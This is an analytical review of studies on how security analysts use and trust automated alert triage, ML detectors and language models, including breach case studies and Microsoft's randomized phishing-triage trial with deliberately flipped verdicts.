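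Analysts had problems with Situ's scores mainly because they did not understand them. Before the test, the researchers explained the calculation and answered questions, but only one analyst later claimed to understand it. Another concentrated on scores above a cut-off of their own and dismissed events that transferred little data, which is risky because an intruder's commands can be very short. A third knew that the scores should help to reveal a sequence of attack steps, but not how to decide which unusual events to investigate.

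The analyst who claimed to understand the scores reached more correct conclusions with Situ than any other analyst, and had the lowest share of false ones, at 43%. With the malware detector, however, the same analyst had the highest share of false conclusions, at 67%. Understanding the score may have helped, but one person's results aren't enough to show that.

The malware detector's score needed less interpretation. The confidence level that came with it was always 100%, so it could not help anyone decide which file to examine first, and it made one analyst suspicious.

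Oesch and colleagues were surprised to find no correlation between experience and performance. With Situ, an analyst with two months' experience did as well as one with five years' and better than one with eight. But six people are too few to rule out a benefit of experience. The analysts rated Situ's usability at 65 and the malware detector's at 57, on a scale where 68 is average, but still said they would use both tools at work.

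### What operators lose when software decides

In both studies, the analysts made the decisions themselves. Software increasingly recommends a decision or makes it for them, which can reduce their understanding further. People who only supervise an automated task tend to lose track of the situation and get out of practice, so they do badly when they have to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

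How much operators lose should depend on which part of the work the software does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, provide a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. It divides automation into four stages, which would look like this for svc-backup:

- Information acquisition: software collects the log entries about the account.
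- Information analysis: software combines them and estimates that an outsider probably controls the account.
- Decision and action selection: software recommends disabling the account.
- Action implementation: software disables it.

Designers can also choose how much to automate within each stage. At the decision stage, the software might offer the analyst several options, act unless she objects, or act without asking her.

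A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It counted a later stage, or a higher level within a stage, as more automation. For each experiment, it ranked the systems by degree of automation and by the operators' results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

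| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, performance was generally better while the system worked and worse after it broke down. The evidence on situation awareness was weaker. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The experiments measured awareness in different ways, such as freezing the screen or counting errors, which may explain some of the disagreement.

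The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared software for analysing information with software for choosing an action. The average tau was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This is the main evidence that automating the decision does more harm than automating the work that leads up to it, but it is thin because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured what happened after a breakdown.

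The difference may arise because an analyst who has to choose an action must first understand the situation. If software only collects and combines the evidence about svc-backup, an account that the company's backups depend on, she still has to read it before she disables the account, but if the software recommends disabling it, she can agree without reading the evidence. When the recommendation is wrong, she has to start her investigation from the beginning, possibly with an intruder already on the network.

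Applying these results to a SOC requires some caution. In all but four of the experiments, the participants were students, and the tasks came from fields such as aviation and process control. After a breakdown, the operators had to do the whole task by hand, but triage software is more likely to fail by closing an alert about a real attack, and the analyst then gets no signal to take over. The damage could be greater than in the experiments because she doesn't know there is anything to recover from.

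Jamieson and Skraaning, who have debated such models with other human-factors researchers, object more fundamentally. They doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they consider such systems essentially unpredictable. A SOC with many tools and an active opponent is arguably such a system. The 18 experiments are a good reason to test software that makes triage decisions with working analysts, including on cases where the software is wrong, but they cannot be used to predict how large the loss will be in a particular SOC.

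### Alerts before three breaches

Records of real breaches reveal where a response stopped, though seldom what the people involved were thinking.

In November and December 2013, thieves stole financial and personal information on as many as 110 million customers of the American retailer Target, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target's FireEye detection system had raised alerts on 30 November and 2 December. A security team in Bangalore documented the intrusion and warned the lead team at headquarters in Minneapolis, which did not react. Dice Insights' *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014) relays this account from Bloomberg, whose reporters could not find anyone who could explain why headquarters did not react.

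The analysts in Bangalore evidently took the alerts seriously enough to escalate them, so the failure came later. It is unclear whether the staff in Minneapolis overlooked the warning, judged it harmless or expected somebody else to act. The Senate report can't settle this because its staff worked from previously reported information, as IBTimes UK noted.

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) had more than one chance to stop the ransomware attack that crippled it in 2021. Later accounts draw on the timeline in PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE commissioned. On 31 March, antivirus software on the first infected computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use. The Irish Times reports that the software was in monitoring mode and that the HSE identified no incident in the following five weeks.

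On 7 May, the software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers, and on several more in the days that followed. HHS, the American health department, notes in its summary of the case that nobody acted appropriately on these alerts. The Stack reports that staff did not escalate them and that the HSE could not effectively investigate alerts across its network. On 12 May, Beaumont Hospital identified malicious activity and alerted the HSE, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General. The HSE did not start a central response, and the attackers set off the ransomware on 14 May.

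The HSE's response failed at several points. In March, there is no sign that anyone responsible for security saw the alert. In early May, the alerts stayed in the antivirus system or reached only the staff who maintained it. The hospital then escalated its finding, but the HSE did not act on the warning. Better training in reading alerts would have helped little without people whose job was to read them and coordinate a response.

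The 2023 breach of 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses, is a clearer example of people seeing an alert but misreading it. Attackers tampered with an update to the company's desktop application. From 22 March, customers reported on 3CX's own forum that their security software was flagging the application. Some suspected a false positive, which seemed reasonable because the update came from a familiar supplier and carried a valid digital signature. 3CX confirmed the compromise on 30 March, after outside security firms had published warnings.

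All three cases now look like obvious mistakes, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* quotes Bloomberg as writing that Target's alerts should have been "impossible to miss". But Target's investigators reviewed the logs only after the US Department of Justice had told the company about the breach, so they knew what to look for. Judging the original decision would require knowing how many similar alerts the team had received that autumn and how many had been harmless.

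Breach reports also leave out the alerts that other teams ignored without consequences. Suppose 1,000 companies dismiss the same kind of alert and one of them is breached. Investigators will find a dismissed alert at that company, but the breach alone doesn't prove that dismissing it was unreasonable. With the costs assumed earlier, $20 for a check and $50,000 for a missed attack, a one in 1,000 chance of an attack would have justified checking at all 1,000 companies, including the 999 that had no breach.

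Criticism of the HSE depends less on hindsight, because others acted without knowing the outcome. According to the law firm BLG (2022), one independent hospital and the Department of Health responded to alerts about the same attackers and blocked the ransomware, in part by forcing password resets. They may have had clearer alerts or more staff, but their actions show that a successful response was possible with what people knew at the time.

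### Adapting alerts to a watchkeeper's workload

An operator can also miss the meaning of an alert because she is too busy. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system that would take this into account on a submarine. In the paper's concept, the watchkeeper who tracks other vessels and plans the use of weapons also monitors a security display covering nearly 1,000 devices. Some alerts never clear because they result from how the boat's systems were installed, and these persistent alerts encourage the cry-wolf effect.

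The system would estimate the watchkeeper's workload from data that the submarine already records, so nobody would have to wear a sensor. More than 15 tracked vessels, an open torpedo tube or three manoeuvres within an hour would each indicate a high load. The system would then handle low-value alerts itself, show the watchkeeper only the most serious ones and highlight the most important step in the reasoning. Separately, it would estimate how exposed the boat is to a cyber attack, and would escalate alerts more readily while external communications are active.

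Nobody has yet tested the proposal with watchkeepers. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim as a hypothesis that such data can predict how well a person reviews alerts, and the thresholds are provisional. They also recognise that a watchkeeper might start to approve whatever the system decides. To counter this, they propose keeping all hidden alerts for later audit and regularly making the watchkeeper review a sample. In a useful trial, researchers would freeze the display just after a busy period, when the system had handled many alerts without the watchkeeper seeing them, and ask the watchkeeper what had happened on the network.

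## Do operators trust detectors whose reasoning they cannot see?

An analyst can rely on a detector without understanding it. She can't see why the classifier gave svc-backup a score of 0.87, but she still has to decide how much to trust it. Whether she trusts it the right amount depends partly on what she knows about the classifier.

### What trust is based on

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust between people, in organisations and in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their view, trust guides people's behaviour when automation is too complex to understand completely, as a black-box detector is for the analyst.

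They distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on:

- Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. For example, the analyst knows that eight of the detector's last 400 alerts concerned attacks.
- Process is how the automation works. She knows that the classifier gives a lot of weight to encoded text.
- Purpose is why the developers built it, and whether the SOC is using it for that. She knows that they trained it to find ransomware.

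Operators cannot see how a black-box detector reaches its decisions. The vendor can still explain the detector's purpose, and the SOC can still track its results, but neither helps much when the monitored activity changes. For example, if the company's new backup software encodes its scripts, last week's results are a poor guide to tonight's alerts. An analyst who knew how the classifier treats encoded text would expect a burst of false alarms.

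Lee and See also argue that trust can be fragile when it has only one basis. A single embarrassing false alarm might therefore damage trust in a black-box detector more than trust in a readable rule. This is an inference, because much of the research behind this part of their account is about relationships between people.

Lee and See also explain why people do not always rely on systems they trust. People's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, which shapes their intention to use it. They act on that intention only if circumstances, such as the time available, allow it.

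### When trust matches the detector

People can trust a system more or less than its abilities justify. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate distrust with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits of automation.

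Lee and See call trust calibrated if it matches the system's capabilities. This differs from score calibration. The svc-backup company's scores are badly calibrated, but an analyst who knows that 0.87 means about a 2% chance of an attack can still have calibrated trust in the detector.

Analysts should also trust a system's stronger results more than its weaker ones. In the invented month of alerts, 20% of alerts scored 0.95 or higher were attacks, compared with 0.8% of those scored below 0.85. An analyst who trusts both groups equally is wrong about at least one of them. Her trust should also vary with the task and over time, since the same detector may be good at finding ransomware, poor at finding stolen passwords, and worse at both in the week after a software update.

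An analyst who can judge a detector only by its record will find it hard to tell how accurate it is. Suppose its precision is 4% and she opens 100 alerts. She has a 23% chance of finding two attacks or fewer, and two is what she would expect from a detector half as precise. She also learns almost nothing about recall, because she never sees attacks that raised no alert. A SOC can judge the detector better by pooling outcomes from the whole team and running simulated attacks.

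People inclined to trust automation are not necessarily careless with it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

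### What an anomaly score leaves out

Anomaly detectors have a further problem, which Sommer and Paxson described in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) as a semantic gap. The detector reports that an event is unusual, but the operator needs to know what the event means for the organisation's security. A detector could correctly report that svc-backup has never launched an encoded script before, but the cause could be either a software update or a break-in.

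If the detector listed the features that made the event unusual, the analyst would know why it was flagged, but she would still need to find out whether anyone had updated the backup software. That information is in a maintenance record that the detector may never have had access to. The naval analysts who used Situ had a similar difficulty.

### What practitioners want from machine-learning tools

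Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. They recruited them between November 2021 and September 2022, partly through their own contacts and a freelance marketplace. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts, while 12 of the 18 had helped develop tools. The interviews are therefore better evidence about people who choose and build detectors than about people who triage alerts all day.

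Participants valued machine learning for finding patterns that nobody could write a rule for. One researcher gave the example of an intruder with a stolen password, who clicks and moves through pages differently from the account's owner. Others valued it for handling volumes of data that people can no longer go through by hand.

The participants' main complaint was false positives. One manager said that customers immediately throw out a tool if its false-positive rate annoys them. Mistakes are also harder to correct in a model than in a rule, because an engineer can add a clause to a rule but has to retrain a model on many new examples of the case it got wrong. Ten participants used machine learning and rules together, and six said that machine learning should not be used alone.

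Thirteen of the 18 participants said machine-learning tools were hard to use, while only two said this about rules. But participants did not always understand rules either, and a rule can be nearly as opaque as a classifier to people who didn't write it. The same manager said that when an alert puzzles his staff, they ask, "Who wrote the signature?" and go to find that person.

Mink and colleagues conclude that accuracy is still a key obstacle to SOCs adopting machine learning, although researchers often assume that the obstacle is a lack of explanations. The team counted the factors that participants mentioned when discussing their choice of tool, but did not ask them to rank accuracy against explanations.

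| Factor | Participants who mentioned it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in normal use | 10 |
| Usability, including understandable output | 10 |
| Fit with existing systems and staff | 9 |
| Cost in money, time, data and computing | 9 |
| Ability to adapt | 5 |
| Resistance to attackers | 4 |

Accuracy and usability have equal counts, and usability also includes tasks such as setting up the tool. The counts suggest that an understandable detector must still be accurate and fit the SOC's systems, but they can't show which of these qualities a buyer would give up first.

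### Which explanations they preferred

The interviewers then described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help. The svc-backup versions in the table are invented.

| Explanation | For svc-backup | Expected it to help (of 18) | Had met it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | "Encoded script, run at 02:13" | 15 | 3 |
| Relevant history | "This account was involved in an earlier attack" | 16 | 4 |
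| Similar examples | "Resembles three known attacks" | 16 | 3 |
| Confidence | "90% confident that this is malicious" | 14 | 7 |

Nearly all of the 18 participants liked nearly every type of explanation. Most had never encountered three of the four types, and people often like features they have not had to use. But 12 said some explanations would be unhelpful in at least some cases. Only seven said explanations would make them more likely to adopt a machine-learning tool, and three said explanations would make no difference.

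Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the event itself. Several thought features, history or similar examples could help them understand the event, but nobody said this about the model's confidence. Mink and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on explaining models and neglected the context analysts need. This is close to Sommer and Paxson's point, because explaining the model may not explain the event.

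Participants wanted similar examples from their own organisation and from recent months, since a match from a different company years ago could mislead them. Some also asked for advice on what to do next, such as which addresses to block. Others were wary of such advice because a bad suggestion could make matters worse or contradict the SOC's playbook. One engineer wanted to see how 50 experienced colleagues had prioritised the same kind of alert. That would save time but also spread any mistake those colleagues had made.

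Opinions about confidence scores were divided. One researcher found them unsettling in security work, where "you don't want to be 72% confident". A manager liked them because a SOC could make it policy to manually investigate anything below 70%. That policy would work only with calibrated scores. At the svc-backup company, every alert scores at least 0.80, so the policy would require no manual investigations, even though 98% of the alerts are harmless.

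Participants also recognized that explanations could do harm. One engineer worried that a wrong explanation might convince an analyst that a real attack was a false positive. Interviews can't establish whether this happens, so it would have to be tested in experiments.

### What practitioners accept from language models

Trust is a different problem with language models, because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to test its defences.

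The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses for language models and placed each on a grid by impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow, argued against their own design and rated five risks. The researchers recorded whether each statement came from experience or was a prediction, but in their summary tables they counted a use as experience-based even if only one person had tried it.

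Participants were most positive about using language models to work with text. Almost all found them helpful for summarising reports about new threats. One engineer was testing them for writing incident reports, a job participants called tedious, and later told the researchers that the system had gone into regular use. Another participant pasted in the manual for an unfamiliar wireless controller so that the model could interpret its logs.

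Participants were much more reluctant to let a model make security decisions. About half could imagine one detecting anomalies on its own, but they doubted this was feasible. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," said one red teamer. Another objection was the cost of passing millions of log entries a day through a language model. Participants considered a triage tool feasible and valuable, but most wanted it to assist analysts, not decide for them.

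Some disagreed. One analyst argued that responding late is riskier than occasionally locking the wrong account, which an administrator can unlock the next day. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible travel" alerts, the kind Layman and Roden used in their experiment.

Many participants complained that general-purpose models lack information about their organisation. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information that the backups were scheduled. About half of the participants blamed unreliable answers on missing context of this kind. Thurner and colleagues caution that participants were security experts and might have misjudged why the models failed.

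The participants were unusually interested in the subject. The recruitment message said the study was about language models, and everyone had used one. Most also worked in Western Europe. A random sample of practitioners might have been more sceptical or less informed. The interviews took place over more than a year, during which the models changed quickly, so judgements about what the models can't do may become outdated sooner than complaints about missing context.

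### From false alarms to missed attacks

Thurner and colleagues report a change in what worries practitioners, which one security chief described as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." In earlier studies, people complained mainly about false positives. Mink's participants would drop a tool that raised too many, but they were more forgiving of missed attacks, partly because another tool might catch them. Thurner's participants were most afraid that a model would dismiss a real attack and that an analyst would accept the dismissal.

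Attitudes may have changed less than this suggests, because the two groups were discussing different tools. Mink's participants talked mostly about detectors, which raise alerts. If one detector misses an attack, another can still catch it. Thurner's participants were thinking about models that assess the alerts detectors raise. If such a model wrongly closes an alert, the SOC loses a warning it already had.

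In almost all interviews, participants gave over-reliance the highest rating of the five risks on the researchers' list. The others were invented answers, bias, declining performance over time and data leaks. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that presenting a list may have made these risks seem more important. However, participants had raised concerns of their own before they saw it.

Participants explained over-reliance mainly by human factors, such as inexperience, time pressure, fatigue and habit. One manager said a habit might form when the model works well and an analyst skips a check, then skips it again, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Others thought analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. These explanations are plausible, but participants were describing themselves and their colleagues, and nobody measured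 the behaviour.

Some said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. If they are right, the junior analysts who are commonly thought to benefit most from language models would also be the least able to notice a wrong answer.

A majority wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for a single alert, because a missed attack does far more harm than a needless check. It could backfire when the queue is full, as low precision did with the airport screeners.

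### What analysts ask a language model

Usage logs can provide a check on what people say in interviews about how they work. *LLMs in the SOC* by Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Thurner and colleagues, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts all worked in one SOC at a company that provides security services to others.

In the study by Singh and colleagues mentioned earlier, analysts used language models mainly to understand material. About 31% of the queries were about what a command meant. The researchers could match 93% of the queries to an established list of cybersecurity skills, so analysts were using a general-purpose model for specialist work.

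This broadly matches what Thurner's participants said they wanted. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) also notes that studies consistently find that practitioners treat AI as an aid rather than an autonomous system.

The logs are weaker evidence about how much analysts rely on the model. An analyst may ask only what the svc-backup script does, then close the alert because the model answers that it is a routine backup. A query log can show how rarely analysts ask "is this an attack?" but not how often they base their decisions on the model's answers. Measuring that would require comparing the answers with the analysts' later decisions, especially when the model was wrong.

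The analysts also used the model sparingly. They averaged about seven queries each per month, and a few enthusiasts may have sent most of them. People who consult a model so rarely have little opportunity to develop the habit the manager described. An official log can also omit some use. One of Thurner's participants said employees had forwarded data to their private email accounts to enter it into ChatGPT.

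### Precautions on paper and in practice

Thurner's participants often recommended precautions they had not taken. Most said that a person should verify a model's output, but a few admitted they did not always do so. Since people tend to overstate how careful they are, the number who sometimes skip this check may be higher than reported.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. This technique came up in almost every interview as a remedy for invented answers, but only one participant reported using it. Almost all agreed that hosting a model on the organisation's own machines would prevent data leaks, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOC. Many said that competition left them little choice but to adopt language models, despite any doubts.

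The operators also disagreed about whether explanations would protect them from a model's mistakes. Many wanted to see a model's reasoning and sources to check its answer. But one analyst said the sources are not always reliable, and an engineer had noticed that a model's explanation can be persuasive even when its answer is wrong. Another engineer used language models daily but admitted not fully understanding them.

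That engineer's position does not fit well with what people say in surveys. In Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, 92% of respondents say they cannot trust a defensive AI tool without knowing how it reaches its conclusions. While 89% say they have good visibility into the reasoning behind AI output, 74% are limiting what AI may do on its own until explainability improves. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63% report good visibility and are still limiting AI for this reason. Darktrace sells such tools, and "good visibility" may mean only that the screen shows some kind of explanation.

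SOCs may not control much of this use. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), published by SANS, which trains security staff, reports 444 responses from people who work in security monitoring or operations. The earlier figure of 79% using AI or machine-learning tools comes from this survey. It combines the 36% who have made the tools a defined part of their SOC's operations with the 43% who use them without having done so. The remaining 21% said that their SOC prohibits the tools or that they did not know.

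The most common approach, at 38%, is to use vendors' products without customising them. Another 31% customise existing tools, and 20% build their own. The question covers everything from a classifier inside a commercial detector to a chatbot in a browser tab, so the answers can't show how many SOCs let software influence triage decisions.

Crowley warns that an analyst who trusts a tool is a bigger risk than a bad tool, and says that use outside a defined workflow lacks consistent validation. The percentages don't establish this, because an analyst can check an answer carefully without a written procedure, or follow a procedure without thinking. Informal use is also a problem if nobody records what the model answered and how the case turned out, because the SOC then can't build the performance record it needs to judge a system whose reasoning it can't see.

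## Do operators over-rely on systems that give a single verdict?

Suppose an AI system labels the svc-backup alert "harmless" and the analyst closes it. If an intruder launched the script and she could have found that out, she over-relied on the label. The practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the most serious risk of using language models, but interviews can't measure how often it happens. Researchers can measure this by planting wrong verdicts and comparing people who see them with people who judge the same cases unaided.

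Measuring over-reliance requires an unaided group because people get some cases wrong on their own. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutoring decisions to experienced tutors and to crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. On questions the AI got wrong, tutors who saw its label were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 52% for tutors who saw no label. The label therefore accounts for only about 14 percentage points of the tutors' error rate. For crowdworkers, the label raised the error rate from 54% to 76%.

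### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong output, such as disabling svc-backup because the system flagged a routine backup. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a baggage screener clears a bag containing a bomb because the software drew no frame around it.

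The distinction between errors of commission and omission is less clear when a system labels every item. An analyst who accepts a wrong "harmless" label is following bad advice, as in an error of commission, but the result is a missed attack, as in an error of omission. Knowing which wrong label the analyst accepted is therefore more useful to a SOC than knowing the type of error, since a colleague can still correct a needless escalation but may never reopen a closed alert.

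*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is paying too little attention to whether an automated system is working properly. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both experts and novices, whether they worked alone or in teams, and the review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

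If they are right, a SOC can't solve the problem by hiring senior analysts, warning everyone to be careful or adding a second reviewer, though these measures might reduce it. The tutors were less affected by wrong labels than the crowdworkers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

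Recent estimates of over-reliance among experts also depend on how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the other, matching the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper reports the 38 as an automation-bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

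*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted changed answers in a similar way and found rates of 3.9% among cadets at the United States Military Academy and 9.0% among members of the public. It measured only errors of commission. In both experiments, people answered before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst usually sees the verdict as soon as she opens an alert.

### Microsoft's trial with phishing emails

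The best evidence about security analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Microsoft sells this AI agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or get people to open harmful files). The agent labels each email malicious or not malicious and explains its verdict in a short paragraph. The explanation supports only that verdict, so the agent is close to a single-verdict system for the analyst.

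Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and randomly assigned them to three groups.

- The 52 analysts in the Control group received their emails in random order and knew nothing about the agent.
- The 56 in the Aware group saw the agent's verdict and could open its explanation. The emails it had labelled malicious came first.
- The 59 in the Blind group received the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but without any sign that an AI had sorted them.

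Each analyst classified 25 emails, using screenshots, text files, lists of links and attachments that Microsoft had made safe to open. The emails came from a sample of 93 that Microsoft's own employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of these malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent agreed with them every time. With so few malicious emails, this is limited evidence that the agent rarely misses one, because an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

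The agent's perfect record also left Bono with no mistakes to test the analysts on, so he planted some. In each queue of 25 emails, he reversed the agent's verdicts on one malicious email and one harmless one, and attached plausible explanations. For instance, he gave a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 an explanation the agent had written for a genuine one. The other 23 verdicts, four malicious and 19 harmless, were correct.

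The Aware group also learned that 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct, which exactly matched its accuracy on the emails in the queue. Analysts scored four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and could earn up to $85 depending on how their speed and score compared with other people's.

### Where the gain came from

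Bono reports that the Aware group found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. The figure depends on how accurate the agent is and how many of the emails are malicious.

| Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails | Gain per minute | Share of gain from queue handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% |
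| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% |

"Queue handling" means that analysts read only the emails the agent labelled malicious, while the rest close automatically. The product works this way, but in the trial all the analysts read all 25 emails. Bono then combined the Aware group's answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others. Analysts working through a real queue of mostly malicious emails might behave differently.

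Across all 25 emails, the time saving mostly disappears. The Aware group took 50.5 minutes and the Control group 56.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper labels all its times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50.) The agent therefore saves time mainly by reducing how many emails people read.

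Bono also reports a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. That figure assumes a perfect agent. If analysts read only emails that are certain to be malicious, they can't raise a false alarm, so their precision is always 100%. With an agent at 80% precision and recall, the improvement was 48%.

The less accurate agent may also have lowered recall, which averaged 79% in the Control group and 70% in the Aware group. Adjusted for experience, the estimated loss was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. The trial was too small to establish that recall stayed within 3 points of the Control group's, the example of an acceptable change in Bono's research question. Bono nevertheless takes the result to mean that productivity rose with no loss of protection.

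### Which wrong verdicts analysts accepted

The next table shows how often analysts misjudged each type of email. The Control group never saw the labels.

| Email | Agent's label | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

Correct "harmless" labels cut the share of harmless emails that analysts called malicious from 35% to 14%, but wrong ones led analysts to miss attacks. Aware analysts recognised 54% of the attacks labelled "harmless", compared with 83% for Control analysts, who had no help. This difference of 29 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

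For harmless emails wrongly labelled malicious, the difference was only 6 points and not statistically significant. Nearly half of the Control group also thought these emails were malicious, so they must have looked suspicious to begin with.

### What this means for 1,000 emails

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 119 of them malicious, which is about the rate in Microsoft's sample. The agent catches 80% of the attacks, so it flags 95 of them and labels the other 24 harmless. Its precision is also 80%, so it flags 24 harmless emails too. If analysts make mistakes at the rates in the trial, the results are roughly as follows.

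| Who reads what | Attacks missed | False alarms | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent read everything | 21 | 311 | 39 hours |
| Analysts with the agent read everything | 22 | 133 | 32 hours |
| Analysts with the agent read only flagged emails | 35 | 13 | About 6 hours |
| Nobody reads anything, and the agent decides | 24 | 24 | None |

The 22 in the second row are 11 attacks that analysts dismiss even though the agent flagged them (12% of 95) and 11 that they miss because they accept the agent's wrong "harmless" label (46% of 24). In the third row, all 24 attacks that the agent misses get through, plus the same 11 flagged attacks that analysts dismiss. The time in that row is uncertain because the paper gives no separate time for flagged emails, but its published gains imply between five and seven hours.

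An analyst with the agent misses about as many attacks as one without it, although the agent is right about most emails. It helps her recognise some attacks but leads her to overlook about as many others. The main benefit of reading every email with the agent is far fewer false alarms.

Closing the "harmless" emails unread saves another 26 hours and lets 13 more attacks through, or one for every two hours saved. Compared with having no agent, it saves 33 hours and lets 14 more attacks through. (The increase is about ten if we use the Control group's overall recall of 79%.) For this queue alone, closing emails unread is worthwhile only if two hours of an analyst's time are worth more than catching one of these attacks. That may be true of some crude phishing, since at least one recipient has already become suspicious, but not of an email that gives an intruder the password to a company's servers.

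The agent compares much better if the team can't read every email anyway. In six hours without the agent, analysts would read about 150 of the 1,000 emails and find about 15 attacks. With the agent, they would find 84 in the same time. A SOC could also spend the hours it saves on other alerts and might catch more than 13 attacks there. Bono argues that teams that once considered reported emails a poor use of their time may now find them worth triaging.

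He also argues that there is little point in showing analysts the "harmless" emails because they usually agree with the agent. The example only partly supports this, because analysts who read those emails still catch 13 of the 24 attacks among them and would catch none if they didn't read them.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against having people make the final decision. When analysts review only flagged emails, they remove 11 false alarms but also dismiss 11 real attacks, so their review does more harm than good if a missed attack is worse than a false alarm. This result depends on the assumed 80% precision. If the agent were less precise, analysts would have more false alarms to remove.

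### Did the analysts rubber-stamp?

Bono writes in his abstract that the analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". In his discussion section he drops "malicious" and extends the claim to the agent's verdicts in general. The trial doesn't support this broader claim, because analysts accepted 46% of the agent's wrong "harmless" verdicts, though they overturned the other 54%.

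The narrower claim is plausible but not well established. Each analyst saw only one email wrongly labeled "malicious". A 6-point difference between groups of 56 and 52 people could reflect anything from a 13-point fall in mistakes to a 25-point rise, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect.

Bono's other evidence is that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group, which people who simply accepted the label would not do. But the extra time could have two other causes. Nearly all the malicious emails came at the start of the Aware group's queue, when analysts were still learning the task, while in the Control group they could appear anywhere. Aware analysts also had an extra file to read, the agent's explanation.

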